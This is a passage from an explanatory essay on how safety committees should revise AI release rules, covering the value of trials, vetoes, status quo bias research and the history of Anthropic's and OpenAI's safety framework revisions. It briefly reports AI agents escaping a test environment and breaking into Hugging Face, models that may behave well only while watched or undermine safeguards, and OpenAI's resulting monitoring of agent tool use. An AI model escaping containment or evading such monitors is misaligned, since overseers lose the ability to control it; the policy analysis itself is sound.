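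Suppose a looser rule has a value of +1 unit per quarter if a system is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, while the current rule has a value of 0 either way. The council looks ten quarters ahead, and the chance that the system is safe is again 60%. After one quarter of either use or laboratory testing, the council knows for certain whether the system is safe. The table shows the average value of each choice.

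| Choice | Harm stops when the council tightens the rule | Harm continues whatever the council does |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen now | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Test for a quarter, then decide | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Wait a quarter without testing, then loosen | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Release to a tenth of users for a quarter, then decide | 5.4 | 5.1 |

If the harm is reversible, the council should loosen the rule now. An unsafe system would do harm for only one quarter, and the council would get the benefits of a safe one sooner. If the harm is irreversible, loosening the rule now is still better than keeping it forever, but testing first is much better, by 3.4 units. This is the value of waiting, and it comes from what the council learns in the meantime. If the council learned nothing, waiting would only delay the same risk.

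Economists who study AI regulation disagree mostly about how society learns the size of the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that learning about harms mainly from real use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this debate in Economic Policy, argues that the case for a pause rests on what can be learned during it.

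A small release can be a good compromise when laboratory tests would miss the problem, as the last row of the table suggests. But that row is based on the assumption that releasing a system to a tenth of the users would cause a tenth of the harm. A single customer might use an unsafe system to cause a disaster, and a system may not stay within the trial's limits, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

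Vetoes can make even a reversible harm permanent. Suppose the harm would stop if the council tightened the rule again, but the Developer profits from the release and would veto any tightening. The Trustee should then use the table's right-hand column, where loosening now is worth 2.0 to her instead of 5.6, so she insists on testing first. Without the Developer's veto, she would agree to loosen immediately.

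However, a committee can wait too long if everyone must agree to stop waiting. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models a group that gathers evidence before deciding. The group learns too little when any member can end the inquiry, and it may learn too much when all must agree to end it. In laboratory experiments reported in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, groups deciding by majority were especially hasty.

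*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) describes how waiting can destroy an agreement. Two factions must both approve a project that costs each of them something but benefits only one, and they don't yet know which. If the benefit is 1 and the cost to each faction is 0.3, both can support the project only while each has at least a 30% chance of benefiting. If they learn which faction will benefit, the other blocks the project permanently. Similarly, two governments might agree on a shared AI rule more easily before they know whose companies it will favour. Ginzburg finds that such committees often wait too long, and that a deadline for approval can help.

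### Disputed evidence and new models

In the council's trial, all five members started with the same belief and drew the same conclusion from each quiet quarter, but real members may differ on both. If the Trustee starts at 40% instead of 60%, she reaches 95% after 6.7 quarters instead of 5.1. The delay is fairly small because evidence gradually outweighs the starting belief.

A disagreement about *λ* matters far more. The Trustee may think that an unsafe system would cause only one noticeable incident every ten quarters, because attackers hide their work or the system behaves well while closely watched. Her *λ* is then 0.1, and she needs more than 25 quiet quarters, or over six years, to be persuaded. If she thinks the trial couldn't reveal the kind of harm she fears, no number of quiet quarters will persuade her. The council would therefore benefit from agreeing before the trial on what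 an unsafe system would probably do during it and how quickly anyone would notice.

In the formula, one incident proves that the system is unsafe, but in a real trial the members may also disagree about what counts as an incident. The Developer might blame a customer's mistake or a badly designed test, and the Trustee might treat a near miss as proof of danger. Each has a reason to interpret events in favor of the rule they already prefer.

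Frequent new models can also keep members from becoming confident enough. Suppose the developer replaces its system every two quarters, and each new model is different enough that the members start again at 60%. Their confidence rises to 80% before each replacement, then falls back to 60%, so the Trustee never reaches 95%, however long the company goes without an incident. She might reach it if the council could learn something about each new model from the previous one's record, but evidence from a weaker model may be of little help in judging a stronger one's new abilities.

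### A stricter rule can be the experiment too

In these examples, the looser rule is the risky policy and the current rule is the safe one. A stricter rule can also be the risky policy. Suppose the council considers requiring outside experts to test every model before release. Nobody knows whether the tests will catch dangerous models or how long they will delay safe ones, and the council can't fully find out until it requires the tests.

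The same formula applies, but *p* is now the probability that the requirement is workable. Suppose the Developer thinks this probability is 60%, and that an unworkable requirement would cause a serious delay once every two quarters on average. If it wants 95% confidence before it accepts the tests permanently, it needs 5.1 quarters without such a delay. The Developer now fears the loser trap, because the Trustee could veto a return to the old rule even if the tests turned out to be unworkable. If the Developer vetoes the trial for this reason, the council never learns whether the tests were workable.

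Keeping the current rule may not be safe. In both Strulovici's and Anesi and Bowen's models, the safe policy yields the same known benefit throughout, but an unchanged release rule can become laxer relative to the risks as systems improve. The Trustee might then see outside testing as the safe choice and the current rule as the risky one, while the Developer sees the opposite.

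## Is refusing to change an agreed rule a bias or a sound choice?

A Developer that calls the current rule the safe choice may be right, or it may simply prefer what it is used to. Suppose the council's rule requires four weeks of outside testing for each new model, and the members turn down a proposal for five. They may feel attached to four weeks because it is the existing rule. They may be cautious because they can't tell whom the change would hurt. Or they may have promised to keep the rule, and other people may be relying on it. Better information could persuade the cautious members, but it might have little effect on the attached ones, and those keeping a promise may be right to ignore it. These motives are separate from the strategic fear of a later veto.

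### A preference for what already exists

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision and offered two to four options. Some students saw the options as a plain list, while others read that one option was already in place. No student was paid or answered two versions of the same question.

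In one question, students divided a road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. The table shows how many students chose each option when they had four to choose from.

| Share for car safety | Chosen when it was the current budget | Chosen when no budget was current | Chosen when another budget was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60% | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% | 21% | 24% |
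| 30% | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Across all the questions of this type, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that when two options would otherwise be equally popular, the one already in place gets 59% of the choices. Unpopular options gain the most from being in place.

The existing level also matters when people can choose any number on a scale. In another question, students acted as a water commissioner and decided how much water a town should get during a drought. Those who read that the previous commissioner had allowed 100,000 acre-feet chose 153,000 on average, and those who read 300,000 chose 200,000. So about a quarter of the difference between the starting levels carried over into the students' decisions. This may be reasonable, because a new commissioner could assume that the last one had relevant knowledge.

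People who keep the same choice year after year may simply still like it. Showing bias requires comparing them with people choosing for the first time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did this with the health plans of Harvard employees, only about 3% of whom switched plans in a year. Among those aged 32 to 41, the plan that had dominated in 1980 covered 33% of employees who had enrolled before that year, but only 12% of recent arrivals. Some of this loyalty could be sensible, since leaving the plan might have meant leaving a trusted doctor.

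*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. The original samples were small and had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. The bias reappeared in three of the four questions and was strongest for the road safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current budget as when another option was. The bias was largely absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing a colour has almost no downside and a certain result, whereas people may have imagined hidden downsides in the other questions. If so, part of the apparent bias in those questions was caution about such downsides.

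All these people decided alone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect organizations and groups to add further pressure towards the status quo, but they didn't test this. Even without that pressure, voting can magnify a small individual bias. Suppose each council member would be equally likely to support either of two rules if neither were in place, but has only a 41% chance of supporting the new rule when the other is already in place. If the members vote independently, the chance of a majority for change falls from 50% to 33%. If the Developer and the Trustee each have a veto, the chance that the change passes falls from 22% to 13%.

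Discussion could weaken the bias if one member points it out, or strengthen it if nobody wants to be the one who challenges a settled rule. Records of real committees, such as the Bank of Israel's, don't easily show which happens, because a committee that needs several votes to make a change would be slow to act even without the bias.

### Caution when nobody knows who will gain

Rational voters can also refuse a change that would benefit most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) examines why governments so often reject freer trade when economists expect it to raise total income. In its example, 40% of people work in an industry that will certainly benefit from a reform, and the other 60% work in one that will shrink. A third of those in the shrinking industry will move and end up better off, but nobody knows which third. Each person will either gain or lose 0.2.

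After the reform, 60% of the population would be better off and would vote to keep it. Before the reform, each person in the shrinking industry has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of 0.067. Everyone in that industry therefore votes no, and the reform fails 60% to 40%. Five companies voting on a shared testing standard would be in the same position if two knew they would gain from it and the other three knew only that one of the three would.

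Uncertainty can also help a bad reform to pass. In the opposite example, 30% of people will gain 0.3 each and 70% will lose about 0.067 each. The 10% in the winning industry know they will gain. Everyone else is unsure whether they will gain or lose, but expects to gain 0.015 on average. The reform therefore passes unanimously, and 70% of people later discover that they have lost.

Fernandez and Rodrik argue that adopting a bad reform is easier to correct than rejecting a good one, because voters learn who lost from the bad reform and can repeal it at the next vote. When they reject a good reform, they learn nothing new, so they reject it again.

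A government can get past this obstacle by imposing the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. A law that forces AI developers to accept outside testing might also win over some opponents, once they find that they pass the tests easily and their rivals don't. But the four trade reforms are well-known successes, and authoritarian governments can also silence people who lose, so these examples don't show that imposing a reform usually reveals hidden support.

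Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, a reply with the same main title, doubts that uncertainty generally works against good reforms. In his simplest example, 60% of voters will gain 1 from a reform and 40% will lose 2, and everyone faces the same odds. If voters knew who would gain, the majority would pass the reform, although it lowers total income. Because they don't know, they expect to lose 0.2 on average and reject it. In this example, uncertainty blocks only changes that make people worse off overall.

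Ciccone also points out that a reform can create its own supporters. Some workers who would have voted against freer trade will move into the growing industry once the reform is in force, and will then want to keep the reform. Similarly, a company that opposed a testing rule may later build a business around it.

The most useful result for a safety committee may be Fernandez and Rodrik's finding that people may refuse a temporary reform that they would accept as a permanent one, because they must invest before they can benefit from it. Suppose a testing laboratory would cost the Developer 3 units to build and would then bring in 2 units a year from cautious customers. The Developer would end up 1 unit worse off if the rule lasted one year, but 1 unit better off if it lasted two. A Developer that fears being locked in would instead prefer a temporary rule, so a sunset clause could win over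 one developer and put off another.

### The case for a rule that is hard to change

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is worth little if the company drops it the first time it becomes expensive. Everyone knew when the company made the promise that keeping it would cost money. If that cost is a good enough reason to change the rule, the rule never constrained anybody. The decision-makers will also be judging the evidence under pressure, with a finished model waiting and a competitor about to launch. They may sincerely come to believe that the test was too strict.

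A rigid rule can also change what other people do. Suppose two developers have each promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test. Compared with releasing such a model, holding back leaves a developer 3 units better off if its rival also holds back and 2 units worse off if its rival releases. It can expect to gain from holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. That is hard to believe if the rival's managers can quickly rewrite the rule, and much easier if the change needs an independent trustee's consent. A developer whose rivals aren't bound gets no such benefit, which may help explain why companies find these promises hard to keep alone. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

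James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) gives the classic account of what unanimity offers. It compares two drawbacks of deciding as a group. The first is the harm a member suffers when others decide against her interests. This harm falls as more votes are required, and it reaches zero under unanimity because she can block the decision. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more votes are required and becomes especially high near unanimity, when every member can hold out for a better deal.

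The best voting rule minimizes the combined losses from unwanted decisions and bargaining. Suppose the council expects its members to lose 6 units a year from unwanted decisions and 1 from bargaining if a change needs three votes, 2 from each if it needs four, and none from unwanted decisions but 6 from bargaining if it needs five. Four votes is then best, with a total loss of 4, compared with 7 for a simple majority and 6 for unanimity. If an unwanted decision could be catastrophic, unanimity may be worth the extra bargaining.

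Unanimity, however, protects members only from changes to a safety rule. It doesn't help the Trustee when the existing rule is already too lax, so the argument for requiring unanimity to loosen a rule is much stronger than the argument for requiring it to tighten one.

### The case against it

A committee that keeps a safety rule for consistency may not make people any safer if it wrote the rule before it had much evidence and guarded against the wrong danger. Suppose the rule requires extensive tests of whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon, but the first serious incident comes from AI agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. If the rule is hard to change, developers will keep spending their testing time on biological weapons, and the committee can't easily make them test for escapes.

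A committee that always defers to the existing rule may never find out that the rule is wrong. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski weighs this lost learning against any benefits of deference. He studies a remedy called adaptive diversification, in which a decision-maker applies different policies to different people at the same time and shifts towards the better one as results come in. He first developed the approach for a single planner, then extended it to voting and to negotiation between two parties.

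The council could do something similar by testing a random half of the next twenty models with a new method and the rest with the old one. It would soon learn which method was slower and more expensive, but much less about which was better at catching dangerous models. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that a group of ten contains none. A trial of this size could therefore make a stricter method look like a waste of money even if that method would eventually prevent a disaster.

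Whether refusing to change a rule is sound depends partly on whether the committee could have foreseen the reason for changing it. Lost revenue and impatient investors are foreseeable, and a rule that gives way to them has failed at its purpose. A change is easier to justify when the committee discovers that a required test doesn't measure the danger, because people relying on the rule presumably wanted protection, not the test itself. A developer will often have both kinds of reason at once, as when it finds real faults in a test that has just become expensive, and outsiders will have trouble telling which reason mattered more.

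### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether someone is defending a position only because it is the existing one. They write about whether society should use genetics to raise human intelligence, but they intend the test for other reforms too. If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, she has to explain why the present level is better than anything near it. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

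The council's Expert opposes extending outside testing from four weeks to five, because the extra week would delay useful products. When asked, she also opposes shortening it to three, because the testers would miss things. She is therefore claiming that four weeks is better than either alternative. Few possible lengths can be better than the lengths just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the existing rule were one of them, and she needs to give a reason for thinking it is.

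She may have a good reason to keep the period at four weeks. The testers' main experiment might take that long, so cutting a week would ruin it and adding one would gain nothing. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reason when something has pushed the present level towards the best one, as evolution has done with the size of the human heart relative to the body. They add that it fails when conditions have changed. Four weeks may have been right for last year's models but too short for this year's.

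The Expert could also say changing the rule would be expensive, because the testers would need new contracts and staff. This is valid if the one-off cost is bigger than the lasting benefit. Or she could say a change in either direction is risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone is no reason to stay put, since a change may also turn out better than expected. She would have to argue that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

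They also propose a *double reversal test*, which imagines that the change has come about by another route and considers whether the person would undo it. Suppose a shortage of computing power slows the testers down, and the council extends testing to five weeks to keep it as thorough as before. Then the shortage ends, and five weeks allows more thorough testing than the council asked for. If the Expert wants to go back to four weeks, she probably does think four weeks is best. If she would rather keep five, she may have objected to the original proposal mainly because it was a change. She could still be consistent if she objected only to the trouble of switching, which the council has already gone through.

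The test is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. It isn't suspicious to reject both one week and eight weeks, because the best length could easily lie between them. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks they have missed one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

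Safety rules raise two further difficulties. Unlike the average level of human intelligence, four weeks is a figure somebody chose, and they may have chosen it well. It would therefore be less surprising if four weeks were better than either three or five, at least while the rule is new. A promise can also make the present level better than nearby ones just because it is already in place. If rivals and governments have made plans around four weeks, moving to three or five could damage their trust, even if either would have been an equally good place to start.

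### A committee whose members disagree

The reversal test can wrongly indicate bias when it is applied to a whole committee. In calm conditions, the council rejects both 3 and 5 when its rule is 4, so it seems to consider 4 the best rule, although only the Expert thinks 4 is better than both. The Developer would gladly accept 3, and the Trustee would gladly accept 5. The council would also reject a small change in either direction from a rule of 3 or 5, although 3, 4 and 5 can't all be better than their neighbours. The members' vetoes explain these rejections without any bias.

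One therefore has to apply the test to each member separately, and even then a member who fears a later veto may vote against her own opinion. The test also can't show which member has the right aims. The Developer and the Trustee may each give a good explanation for the level they prefer, one based on the drawbacks of delay and the other on the risk to the public.

The test can expose a member who prefers whatever rule is already in place. If the Expert defends 4 when the rule is 4, and a year later defends 5 with equal confidence when the rule is 5, she should be able to say what changed. The council could also borrow Samuelson and Zeckhauser's comparison with newcomers. It could give the evidence to several outside experts who share the Expert's aims, without telling them the current rule, and ask what they would require. If most of them choose 6, she should explain why she prefers the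 current rule.

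## What have AI companies changed in their safety rules, and in which direction?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened some requirements in their safety frameworks and tightened others, often in the same revision. An AI company that changes a safety rule should be able to say what changed, and Anthropic keeps a log of the changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, revised it in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

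Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes votes on revisions to its safety rules. Anthropic's procedure requires board approval, and OpenAI's leadership decides for itself, but outsiders don't know who argued for a change or whether anyone objected. They can only infer the reasons for a revision from its timing, its content and the company's explanation.

The table lists the main changes. Classifying each as looser or stricter takes some judgment, because the companies mostly describe their revisions as improvements or clarifications.

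| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gaps between full tests; fewer fixed testing methods | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion removed; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | New reports on safeguards |
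| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | None clear | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of a weapons threshold, direction unclear | Same |
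| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff sure to see full risk reports | Must disclose when it redacts a report |

### Anthropic's early promises

The first version of Anthropic's policy ranked risk by "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. It defined ASL-2, which covered the company's models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level up. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level of risk looked like before reaching it.

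A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and admitted to several lapses in a public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

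Version 2.0 then allowed six months of improvements to a model between full tests, instead of three. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. This reason is plausible. Anthropic had missed the old deadline before extending it, but only by three days, and it wouldn't have needed another three months just to excuse that.

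The same revision weakened one of the original triggers. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Version 2.0 required only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 protection. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and submitting them to the board for approval. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which also judged whether it had met that burden.

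Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This became a public dispute in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying it had a set process for doing so. The company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching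 those thresholds.

The critics were right on this point. The change log confirms that Anthropic chose not to keep the promise about tests. In the shorter summary on its website, Anthropic calls the March 2025 changes minor and doesn't mention this one.

Also in May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may be true, but the company loosened the standard in the same month it first applied it. Its website listed four directors at the time, so three people could have approved the change if the board decides by simple majority.

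### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations for every developer on its own.

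Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its critical development work, check its models' behaviour regularly and publish risk reports. It could carry out this whole plan without meeting its own recommendation.

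Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

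Anthropic also gave up its firmest promise when keeping it was starting to look more burdensome. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape that requirement, and the company had already started publishing reports on the risk voluntarily.

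GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously welcomed Anthropic's rewrite. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. GovAI values the new reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

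The argument for honesty depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old text. Dropping the promise reduced safety only a little if Anthropic would have broken it anyway, but could reduce safety a lot if the promise would have made the company hold back even one dangerous model. Nobody can now find out, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced that choice.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay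 until it matches them.

The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor has strong safeguards. A single careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from it, much as a single veto holder can block a change in the council. If there are four competitors and each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. If Anthropic has close rivals and one of them is careless, neither promise applies.

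### From version 3.0 to the delay of November 2026

Four more versions followed in less than five months. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought a pause was right, even if the policy did not require one. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports, but not over the rules or the models. Version 3.4 guaranteed unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, because Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew.

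Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice in this period. One way to cross it is for AI to progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind AI models by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. In July, version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should detect AI improvement that drives further improvement, and steady progress might just continue as before.

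This made the threshold harder to cross, but in November Anthropic announced that it had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company bases this finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The finding counts against the idea that Anthropic redefined the threshold to avoid crossing it. Its practical effect is unclear, because some duties under the policy, such as outside review of heavily redacted reports, begin only when a particular model crosses the threshold.

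On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to do research on future ones. The waiting period, which Amodei also announced in the essay, is a new rule, while the delay is a decision about one model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had been considering a change to the policy itself, to keep humans in control of how it develops its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

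Anthropic paused pretraining for six weeks, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Its policy probably didn't require the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei also described the delay as a proactive choice to meet a higher standard.

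Anthropic can change some of its other commitments without amending the policy. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company declared one goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, and took it off the list. That goal was to build a method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them.

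### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the company promised not to release a model if its risk remained above medium after safeguards were applied. The April 2025 version kept only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also moved the risk of models manipulating people's opinions from the framework to other company policies.

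Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped the medium risk limit and that experts were split over the new version, with several praising the company for publishing it at all. A very capable model with good enough safeguards could pass under either version, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the old framework used a risk rating, while the new one relies more on the company's leaders to judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

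The more important change was a clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

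Suppose OpenAI's requirement is 6 on the council's scale and a rival releases a system that would meet only 3. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to anything above 3. How far it dropped would depend on its own finding about the overall risk, and that finding gets easier to make as more dangerous systems appear. If a system that helps hackers is already available, a second one may add little risk. But five developers could each reason this way and together add a great deal. OpenAI argues that holding back protects few people once anyone can get the same help elsewhere.

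The clause makes OpenAI's rules depend partly on what the least careful developer does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's rules did something similar ten months later. OpenAI must at least acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause.

### The rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had found that its next model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Most of the framework dated from 2023, before OpenAI had models that came near the framework's highest thresholds.

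OpenAI said at a briefing that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that at the same briefing, the company's head of research, Mia Glaese, said everything it was doing was meant to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again. Both statements can be true, but the breach clearly shaped the measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

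OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in the later stages of training or in tests. Automated systems inspect the model's activity as it works and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause the work if a likely violation is serious and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

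The 30-minute rule stops a suspicious training run unless staff can agree that nothing is wrong. The run would otherwise presumably continue while they argued about what they were seeing. The rule therefore gives people who want to continue a reason to investigate quickly.

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. But it had changed its working rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before wider release. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company considers it responsible to train its most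 advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal use of those models that involves tools.

These changes tighten OpenAI's rules substantially, and the company adopted them before finishing the document that would normally contain them. It is less clear whose consent they involve. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the Foundation's safety committee may oversee them. It is also disputed who is left to do the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the company says the team still exists.

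### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was applying the 2025 framework when it decided on 1 September that Astra had Critical capability. The framework already included that level and required stronger safeguards for it, so the decision did not change the rule.

The decision about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to classify. OpenAI halted its rollout in late September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards only as a subject for further research. OpenAI therefore seems to have held the model to a stricter standard than its published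 one.

Even so, the decision did not change the rule, and the same text applies to the next model. The decision is good evidence of how cautious OpenAI's leaders were in September 2026, but it doesn't bind them to be as cautious in 2027. Anthropic's delay in November has the same limitation, and counting both decisions as revisions would overstate how strict the written rules had become.

### Vetoes, competition or incidents?

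Anthropic revised its policy eight times in 34 months, in both directions, and only its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer and a majority of its board had to agree. This record roughly fits the pattern expected of a rule that one person can change at will. Such a rule should follow that person's preferred level up or down, because no gridlock interval holds it in place.

OpenAI's leaders faced no clearer veto over their text than Anthropic's did, yet they completed only one revision in three years. The absence of vetoes makes frequent revision possible, but it can't explain why Anthropic revised so much more often. Anthropic may just record smaller changes than OpenAI does. The logs also list only proposals that passed, so outsiders can't tell whether, or how often, Anthropic's directors have refused one.

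A veto over loosening the rules could have mattered most in February 2026. Anthropic only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about version 3.0. If the Trust had held a veto and wanted to keep the pause commitment, version 3.0 could not have passed in its present form. The trustees might have agreed to the change anyway, for the reason GovAI gave.

Competition is the explanation with the strongest direct evidence, because both companies named it. OpenAI's clause refers to rivals' releases, and Anthropic's version 3.0 gives rivals' behaviour as its main reason. A company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could also have used competition as a respectable excuse. Still, neither company mentioned rivals when it only clarified a definition or lengthened a testing interval.

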